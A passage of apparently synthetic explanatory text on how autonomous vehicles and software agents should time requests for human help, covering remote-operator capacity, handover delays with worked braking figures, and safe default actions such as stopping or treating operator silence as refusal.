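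Limited capacity also restricts how sensitive the monitors can be. Each of 500 vehicles would make about one request per hour of driving if it used the warehouse robot's hourly false-alarm setting and asked for help after every alarm. With the setting that gives one false alarm a minute, the mean wait would be 24 minutes, and 480 of the vehicles would be standing still because of false alarms.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests. Marking the area is a better solution than hiring dozens more operators, because one decision can replace hundreds of answers, but a mistake in that decision affects every car in the area.

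### What the mentor theorems leave out

The guarantees for agents that ask a mentor assume that nothing happens between the question and the answer. A car on the road keeps moving or blocks traffic in the meantime, and the right answer may change before the mentor replies.

The guarantees also compare the agent with the mentor, so they offer little protection when the mentor does badly. A mentor may be excellent in the states they normally encounter but have no good option in a state that the agent reached by itself and the mentor would never have entered.

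On the slippery road, braking slows the driverless vehicle by only 2 metres per second every second. It is travelling at 20 metres per second when an alarm sounds 120 metres from the barrier. If it hands over control at that speed and the driver takes the average 2.72 seconds to start braking, the handover is too late and the vehicle hits the barrier at about 12 metres per second. An equally skilled, careful driver who had been in control all along might have been travelling at 10 metres per second and, with the same delay, would have needed only 52 metres to stop.

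If the vehicle instead brakes as soon as the alarm sounds, it stops after 110 metres, including the distance it travels in the half-second before its brakes engage. This avoids the crash, and the driver then takes over a stationary vehicle, which they know how to handle.

Software agents can leave their mentors in a similar position. An engineer would normally back up a database before changing it. If an agent starts the change without a backup and asks for help halfway through, the engineer may be unable to restore the original data. The agent should ask before the first step that the engineer might have done differently.

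### When is it safe to wait for an answer?

It is safe to wait if a default action protects the system for as long as the answer takes, even if it never comes. The default could be to hold a command, slow down or pull over. The system can either start the default when it asks, or allow a fixed time for an answer and start it then. With a fixed time, it needs

time allowed for an answer + response lag of the default ≤ time left until the recovery deadline

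Here the designer chooses how long to wait for the person, so safety doesn't depend on how quickly the person responds. On a dry road, the driverless vehicle's recovery deadline was 4 seconds after onset. If the alarm comes after 1 second and the brakes need half a second to engage, the vehicle can wait at most 2.5 seconds for a driver. That is less than the average takeover time, so the vehicle should brake immediately. After a misspecification alarm, it should brake immediately even if there seems to be enough time to wait, because the deadline itself may be wrong.

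Uber's software had a time limit, but it only slowed the car gradually once the limit passed. Waymo's cars stopped, which protected each car and its passengers, but they had no time limit after which they would move somewhere better. The default action must also be safe for other people, and when a whole fleet takes it at once.

Smith argues that this should affect how regulators classify such cars. On the industry's scale of driving automation, a level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 car can rely on a person to take over. He thinks level 3 is arguably the right label for a car that pauses in a live lane until a remote worker answers, in a way that a human driver wouldn't. He also points out that the cars would have received no answers if the power cut had taken down all wireless communications.

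Software agents often have a much easier default, which is to do nothing until somebody approves. Silence must count as a refusal, since otherwise requests would be approved whenever operators were too busy to read them. But waiting can be harmful. If an agent is responsible for blocking an attack on a network, the attack continues while it waits, so it needs a reversible default, such as disconnecting the affected machine.

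Some situations have no safe default. If an autopilot hands over control close to the ground, the aeroplane can't stop or circle while the pilot works out the problem. The pilot therefore has to be following the approach closely, with hands on the controls, before anything goes wrong.
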